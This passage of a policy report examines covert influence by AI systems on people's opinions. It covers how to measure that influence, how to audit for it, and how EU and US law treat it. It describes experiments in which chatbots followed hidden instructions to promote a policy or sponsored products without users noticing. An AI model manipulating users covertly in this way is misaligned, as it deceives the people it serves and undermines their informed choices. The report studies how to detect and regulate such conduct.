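Chen, Kalla and colleagues propose a framework that covers both questions, based on the political scientist John Zaller's division of persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. A test should therefore estimate how many people a persuader can reach, what it would cost to reach them, and how far the message moves those who receive it. In the product *r* × *d* × *s*, assigning people to a conversation sets *r* to 1 and lets researchers measure *d*. Chen and colleagues estimated *s* with their follow-up survey and made a rough estimate of *r* with their advertisements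 on Meta's platforms.

Under the framework, a company would publish the share of users who encountered a one-sided treatment of a subject alongside any estimate of its effect. The framework needs some adjustment for incidental exposure, because receiving a message usually means taking it in, and a person can have a suggestion on the screen without taking it in. Counting displays will overstate reception, and counting clicks or accepted suggestions will understate it.

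Existing research is weak on most of this. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found only seven studies that met its standards for comparing AI and human persuaders. All seven recruited people from online panels, and five used Prolific. Ten of the twelve effects were changes in attitude or ratings of a message, and only one was a behaviour, people's answers in a quiz. Hölbling and colleagues warn that ratings of how effective a message seems may overstate how well it persuades.

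Carrillo and colleagues object that most experiments involve a single exposure, and that many make people debate prepared claims that may have little to do with their own concerns. To test repeated exposure, they had Italians discuss one topic with the same model in four weekly sessions. Convictions changed little from week to week. But participants still had an assigned topic and nothing else to do, so the experiment tested repeated overt persuasion rather than incidental exposure.

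King (2026) notes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind's laboratory results do not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. The company plans to extend the tests to audio, video, images and AI agents, and is looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held beliefs. None of these additions would measure how many people a tool reaches or how it influences people who are using it for something else.

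### How many people a test needs

Detecting small effects requires very large experiments. Suppose two groups of *n* people answer a question, and their answers have a standard deviation (SD) of 1. Even if the treatment does nothing, the gap between the groups' averages will vary by chance from one experiment to the next. The SD of that gap, called the standard error, is √(2/*n*).

At the 5 percent level, researchers accept a gap as real if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone exceeds that in only 5 percent of experiments. They also want a good chance of detecting an effect that exists, and the usual target is 80 percent. Since 80 percent of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 SD below its centre, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond the 1.96. The effect *d* must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors:

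*d* = 2.80 × √(2/*n*), so *n* = 2 × 2.80² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Researchers can reduce this number by asking for opinions beforehand. If earlier answers explain a share *R*² of the variation in later ones, only the rest counts as noise, and the formula becomes 15.7 × (1 − *R*²) ÷ *d*². The last column of the table assumes that *R*² is 0.75.

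| Effect to detect | SD | People per group | With earlier answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One overt conversation about basic income | 0.36 | 120 | 30 |
| Switching on X's feed algorithm | 0.12 | 1,090 | 270 |
| Covert chatbot, people it reached | 0.068 | 3,400 | 850 |
| Covert chatbot, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 | 13,600 | 3,400 |

The last two rows show how low reach increases the sample a test needs. The covert chatbot argued its side to about half of its users, which halved the average effect and quadrupled the sample needed to detect it.

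Explaining three quarters of the variation is hard because it requires a correlation of about 0.87 between earlier and later answers. But it is achievable, since the narrow margin of error in the eight-week trial implies that Velez and colleagues removed around four fifths of the variation by adjusting for earlier answers and other characteristics. Even then, a two-sided test would detect a true effect of 0.034 SD only about half the time.

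The Gemini 3 Pro test was far too small to detect effects of this size. Groups of 421 and 189 can reliably detect effects of about 0.25 SD or larger, or about 0.12 SD if earlier answers explain three quarters of the variation. Google DeepMind also reported its results as odds of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether somebody switched sides, which discards information and makes small shifts even harder to detect. The test could also have missed a moderate difference between two generations of Gemini.

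### Testing ordinary use

A slant is much easier to find in a system's output than in people's opinions. The covert chatbot brought up basic income in 3.4 percent of conversations. If an auditor held 200 ordinary conversations with it on a similar mix of subjects, the chance of seeing no mention of basic income would be 0.966²⁰⁰, or about one in a thousand. Detecting the chatbot's effect on opinions took more than two thousand people and eight weeks.

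In an output audit, an auditor sends a system the same prompts at regular intervals and compares the replies. Because replies vary by chance, each comparison requires many of them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 55 percent in the share of replies favouring a carbon tax, the auditor needs about 1,560 replies from each date. At ten cents a reply, the two rounds would cost roughly $310. Repeating the audit after every update would also catch changes that a company makes after release.

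The main weakness of an audit is that its prompts may not resemble what people type. Even when Velez and colleagues replayed real opening messages before their launch, they got several times as many mentions of basic income as they later saw in use. Auditors also usually work from fresh accounts, so they miss replies that depend on a user's history. And somebody has to judge whether a change in the replies reflects new facts or a new slant.

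Companies can measure exposure directly by logging how often their systems raise a subject that the user did not. This is inexpensive once a second model is in place to read the conversations, but it reduces users' privacy. For writing tools, the log should include every suggestion shown on screen, because in the experiment on standardised testing, opinions also shifted among people who accepted none. Companies cannot tell from a log whether anybody changed their mind, or detect slants that work by leaving things out.

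Classification errors are a serious problem for rare subjects. Only one conversation in 2,500 on the service built by Velez and colleagues concerned abortion. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of other conversations would produce about 25 false alarms for each conversation that was about abortion, so people would have to check samples by hand. Most companies keep their logs private, and a company that slanted its own product would have little reason to publish them. Audits can be done without the logs and could show outside investigators which ones to ask for.

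Only a randomised trial can show that a slant changes opinions. The best model so far is the eight-week trial, in which participants could earn $32 each and 81 percent answered the final survey. At that response rate, researchers who wanted final answers from 3,400 people in each of two groups would have to recruit about 8,400 and pay them up to $269,000, plus the cost of building and running a service. Without participants' earlier answers, payments would exceed $1 million. Companies with hundreds of millions of users could easily assemble such groups, but experimenting on users' politics without their consent would be hard to defend, and asking for consent may make people wary.

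Researchers can avoid adding a slant by removing something people already see, as Agarwal and Sen did when they hid Google's AI summaries. But in the experiment on X, switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift that switching it on had produced. A trial that removes a feature could therefore find no effect even if the feature had changed opinions earlier. Trial results are also averages, which can be close to zero when a tool pushes different users in opposite directions. Each trial covers only a few topics, so it makes sense to choose those where audits and logs have already shown a slant.

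Delayed surveys are the only way to measure persistence, and small effects make them very expensive. If a covert shift of 0.034 SD faded to 40 percent of its size in a month, roughly as the shift from open conversations with GPT-4o did, researchers would need to detect a difference of 0.014 SD. That would take about 21,000 people per group, even if participants' earlier answers explained three quarters of the variation in their later ones.

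Many participants also leave before the end. Carrillo and colleagues invited 2,545 people, and 814 completed all four weekly sessions. Those who stay may trust AI more than those who leave. If a slanted tool annoys the people it fails to persuade and they drop out, the results will overstate how persuasive it was. Researchers can check for this by comparing dropout rates between groups. They can also pay more for the last survey than for the earlier ones, which is probably cheaper than recruiting replacements.

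## Legal rules on unnoticed influence

Finding a slant in an AI system's output is much easier than proving that it changed anyone's opinion. A rule against concealing a payment is therefore easier to enforce than a rule against harmful manipulation, because it requires proof of the payment rather than proof of an actual or likely effect on people.

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that lead people into harmful decisions by using "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

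The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that they are not binding, so courts may read the Act differently. Under the guidelines, the ban applies only if all four conditions are met. A company must market or use an AI system, and the system must use one of the listed techniques. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently. Finally, the decision must cause somebody significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Commission favours a narrow reading because the fines are so high.

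### Techniques and distorted decisions

The Act does not define "subliminal". The Commission's main examples are things people cannot consciously perceive, such as images that flash by too quickly or words masked by other sounds. The research on mere exposure suggests that these are unlikely to work well for mass persuasion. But the Commission's description also covers influence when people remain unaware of how it works or what effect it has, and it includes "misdirection", which means drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another.

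On that description, a visible autocomplete suggestion could count as subliminal, because most users in the experiments denied that it had influenced them. But *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage of the EU AI Act, describes subliminal components as stimuli "that persons cannot perceive". A court that followed this wording would not treat anything users can read as subliminal.

The Commission defines manipulative techniques as those that are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence behaviour in a way that undermines people's autonomy, often by exploiting cognitive biases. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban on these techniques can apply even when people know about them but cannot resist them. The ban does not require intent to harm, and a system can learn to manipulate from its training data. But the Commission would not apply it if the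 manipulation is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken suitable precautions. A writing tool that leans one way only because its training text did would therefore probably fall outside the ban.

Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. The Commission draws on EU consumer law, under which a trader can mislead people even with accurate information by presenting it in a distorting way. The Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, which is open about the system's objectives and gives people relevant, accurate information. By this standard, the chatbot that covertly argued about basic income did not engage in lawful persuasion, even if everything it said was true.

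The requirement of a distorted decision is harder to meet. A change of opinion counts only if it leads to a decision, such as a vote or a purchase, and the Commission excludes minor influence. It tells authorities to consider the likely effect on an average member of the targeted group, which works for a technique that would sway nearly anyone. But eight weeks of covert mentions changed support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point, so the average user gave the same answer as before. The Commission also lets authorities examine particular individuals, but a randomised trial cannot identify whose answers the mentions changed.

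A company's aim is easier to prove, because a hidden instruction is a written record of it. An authority that relies on the aim does not have to show that distortion has already occurred, but it still has to show that significant harm is likely.

### Harm spread over many people

The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and adds that broader harm to society may compound them. A voter who changes her mind about a carbon tax has suffered none of these four harms. Financial loss counts, but only if it is large enough.

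Suppose that ten million people each buy something through a shopping chatbot. The chatbot raises the share who choose a sponsored product from 20 to 61.2 percent, as in the bookshop experiment, and each person it sways gets a product worth €2 less to them than the one they would otherwise have chosen. The total loss is

10,000,000 × (0.612 − 0.20) × €2 = €8.24 million

No single shopper has lost more than €2. A swindler who takes €20,000 from one pensioner causes a loss about one four-hundredth the size of the shoppers' combined loss, but the pensioner's loss is clearly significant.

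The guidelines are ambiguous on cases like the shopping chatbot. The Commission treats the number of people affected and the cumulative effects of repeated actions as relevant to whether harm is significant, but it also states that individual effects should always be "material and significant in each case". The most natural reading is that scale can make a serious harm worse but cannot make millions of trivial losses significant. Recital 29 mentions harms that accumulate over time, which would help a shopper who lost €2 on each of hundreds of purchases more than hundreds of shoppers who each lost €2 once.

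The argument for adding up small effects is stronger for elections. The Act covers harm to groups as well as individuals, and the Commission lists elections among the sensitive contexts where serious consequences are likely. A change of one percentage point can decide a close race, and the winner's policies may seriously harm some people. But an authority would have to trace that harm back through the election result to the AI system's remarks, and then persuade a court that the ban covers that type of harm. The causal link would be very hard to prove if the effect were as uncertain as the one in the eight-week trial.

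### Three examples

The table shows how the conditions would probably apply to three products. In the last, a company pays to have a chatbot recommend its product, and the user isn't told.

| | Tilted autocomplete | Covert policy mention | Unlabelled sponsored recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banned technique | Likely if the company tilted it on purpose | Likely, because the chatbot hides its aim | Likely, because the chatbot hides the payment |
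| Distorted decision | Doubtful, because the experiments measured opinions | Doubtful, because few people change their minds | Likely if the chatbot argues for the product, doubtful if it only lists it first |
| Significant harm | Unlikely on most public issues | Unlikely on most public issues | Only if the product is costly or dangerous |

All three could break the ban if the subject were different, because the outcome depends far more on what the system promotes than on how well it hides its influence. An autocomplete that steered patients away from a necessary medicine could cause serious physical harm, and so could a chatbot that quietly promoted a dangerous diet. The sales technique that is harmless when used to sell novels could be illegal when used to sell ruinous loans.

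### The AI Act's transparency duties

Article 50 of the Act requires certain disclosures even if no one is harmed. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, together with the enforcement powers of the Commission and national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed some of the Act's other obligations. The amendment left most of Article 50 on schedule. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December, now past, to start marking AI-generated content, and that breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

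Under the first duty, companies must design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with one. In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2026) says this duty covers chatbots and AI bots on social media, but not text autocompletion or recommender systems, because it does not regard people as interacting with those directly. One prominent notice before the first conversation will usually be enough, and the Commission warns companies against showing notices so often that people stop seeing them, an effect called "banner blindness".

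A chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue about basic income could comply by announcing that it is an AI, which its users already know, without mentioning the instruction. The Commission also expects AI agents, which carry out tasks on somebody's behalf, to disclose whom they represent. A lobby group's agent on a neighbourhood forum would therefore have to name the group. Operators of covert networks of fake accounts are unlikely to comply.

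Providers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, including summaries. Software can detect these marks, but readers may not see them. The duty does not cover systems that only select or rank existing material, such as a social media feed or a product list with the sponsor at the top.

Deepfakes must carry visible labels, and so must some AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text or taken editorial control of it. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt, so someone who accepts slanted suggestions while writing her own forum post would not need to label it.

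### Platforms, models and political advertising

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is better suited to small effects on many people. It applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as "very large". These services must assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to civic debate and elections. They must consider how their recommender systems and advertising contribute to those risks, even if no authority has found an individual who suffered significant harm. Online platforms must also explain the main factors behind their rankings, and the very large services must offer at least one ranking option that does not rely on profiling users.

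However, the companies make the first assessment of their own risks, so a small political slant may never appear in that assessment. The DSA also covers only certain kinds of online service. Google's summaries appear inside a search engine that the Commission has designated, but a separate writing program may fall outside the rules on platforms.

The Commission has begun to enforce the DSA. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over a misleading verification badge, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. None of these findings concerned the political effects of X's feed. In January 2026 the Commission extended an investigation of X to cover more of the risks from its recommender system.

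The AI Act places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can follow a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply. Companies that follow the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation partly in terms of large populations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, so its definition is closer to incidental exposure than Article 5(1)(a) is. But the code mainly concerns what a model makes possible, and the developer decides how to test for it. As with OpenAI's framework, a company can list manipulation as a risk and still have no good measure of small effects from everyday use.

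The EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. It requires sponsors and publishers to label political advertisements, explain who paid for them, and disclose any use of AI in targeting them. Targeting people online with their personal data requires their explicit consent. The regulation covers messages from political actors and messages designed to influence a vote or a law, including some that a company produces in-house.

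A covert remark about basic income could therefore count as a political advertisement if a campaign paid for it or if the company was trying to influence a particular bill. It is less clear whether a general attempt to make the policy more popular would count. Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply with the regulation. This may encourage campaigns to rely more on methods other than paid advertising, such as publishing pages for AI systems to cite.

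### Undisclosed advertising

EU consumer law deals with unlabelled sponsorship more directly than the AI Act does. It bans businesses from hiding payments for a higher position in search results, and the Commission acknowledges that it applies even without significant harm. A chatbot that secretly promotes paid products would probably break consumer law even if each customer lost only €2.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC has long treated advertisements that look like independent content as deceptive. In 2013, it warned search engines to distinguish advertisements clearly from ordinary results. In 2016, the department store Lord & Taylor settled FTC charges that it had paid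 for a magazine article and for Instagram posts by fashion influencers without ensuring that readers knew.

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that hides a payment. If OpenAI broke its promise to keep advertisements from influencing ChatGPT's answers, the FTC could also treat the promise as deceptive. It would not have to prove that the answers significantly harmed each user.

The ban on unfair practices requires substantial injury, but the FTC has recognised since 1980 that a small harm to many people can be substantial. In 1988 a federal appeals court accepted this in a case against the pest-control company Orkin, which had raised annual fees on more than 200,000 contracts that promised a fixed price. The increases were small for each customer but brought in more than $7 million. The EU guidelines, on their most natural reading, take the opposite approach. Under the American approach,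 the shopping chatbot's €8.24 million could count as one large injury, although the FTC would also have to show that shoppers could not reasonably have avoided it and that benefits did not outweigh it.

These consumer rules apply to business practices and do little about covert political persuasion. A company whose chatbot quietly promotes basic income is not selling its users anything by doing so. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company had specifically promised that nobody instructs the chatbot to favour a policy, but a vague claim to be "balanced" would be hard to prove false.

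### What each remedy assumes about attention

A label works only if people notice it, understand what it refers to and adjust their judgment. Labels and warnings had little measurable effect in the experiments on policy messages, shopping and autocomplete, but a warning worked much better in political conversations, where people were paying attention. Labels are therefore least promising for incidental exposure. They are still worth having for advertisements because they cost little and give authorities a simple rule to enforce. Machine-readable marks can also help inattentive people if a browser or platform acts on them automatically.

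User control over ranking depends even more on attention, since people have to find a setting, care about it and choose well. Most participants in the experiment on X had been using the default feed, and switching the algorithm off did not reverse its political effect. Regulators could instead require a different default, which would reach people who never open the settings. They would then have to decide which ranking is best for people who have expressed no preference. Even a chronological feed has drawbacks, since on Facebook it showed people more material from untrustworthy sources.

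Bans and audits do not depend on users noticing the influence. A ban relies on an authority to detect the conduct, so its success depends on what the authority has to prove. Company records can show whether a company broke a ban on hidden payments or instructions. If the law instead bans small effects on opinion, the authority may need a long experiment to prove them, and an election may be over before the results arrive.

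Audits suit unnoticed influence because repeated prompts can reveal a slant that no individual user would spot. But an audit protects people only if somebody acts on its findings. If the auditor just publishes a report, protection again depends on users paying attention. Audits also need a standard for a fair answer, which is easier to set for answers about sponsored products than for answers about a carbon tax.

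Companies hold the best evidence on reach, but since October 2025 the DSA has let researchers with approved projects request internal data from very large platforms and search engines. This data could show how many people saw a post or summary without clicking, which outsiders can otherwise only estimate. The process is slow and doesn't itself prevent any influence, but it could help authorities decide which products to audit and whether a ban is worthwhile.

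The most promising approach to incidental exposure is probably to ban hidden payments and hidden political instructions, and to enforce the ban through audits and inspection of company records. This approach would not depend on users noticing the influence or on proof of a small shift in opinion.

### The free-speech objection

Most influence on inattentive people is lawful, and much of it is ordinary speech. A newspaper editor chooses which story goes at the top of the page, and a charity tells its staff which words to use for a policy. Campaign advertisements can move opinions about as much as the covert chatbot did. A ban on persuasion whose effect people don't notice would cover all of this.

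In the United States, the First Amendment sharply limits laws on unnoticed influence. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as protected expression, but left open how far that protection extends to algorithms that respond only to what users do. If courts apply the same reasoning to chatbots, a company's deliberate instruction to favour a policy could have stronger protection than a slant nobody intended, because the instruction may look more like an editorial choice, even though it also seems more manipulative.

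Supporters of regulation can reply that disclosure rules leave companies free to argue for whatever they like. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but upheld requirements to say who was behind political advertisements. Opponents can cite *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), in which the Court ruled that a woman could hand out anonymous leaflets opposing a school tax. But anyone who read her leaflet could see that it was advocacy. People using a biased writing tool do not know that anyone is trying to persuade them, so they have less chance to resist or look for the other side.

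European courts give governments more freedom to restrict political messages. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a British ban on political advertising on television and radio, partly because of the power of broadcasting. The vote was nine to eight, which suggests that a broad ban on lawful political messages would be contentious even in Europe.

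Governments might also misuse a law against slant. A minister who could fine a company for biased answers could decide that criticism of the government was biased. The best response is a narrow rule. An authority could compare a company's instructions and payments with what it told users, and penalise concealment regardless of which side benefited, without having to decide what counts as a balanced answer about basic income. The rule would cover a hidden instruction to promote a policy or a secret deal with an advertiser, but not a writing tool that favours one side because of its training text, however many people use it.
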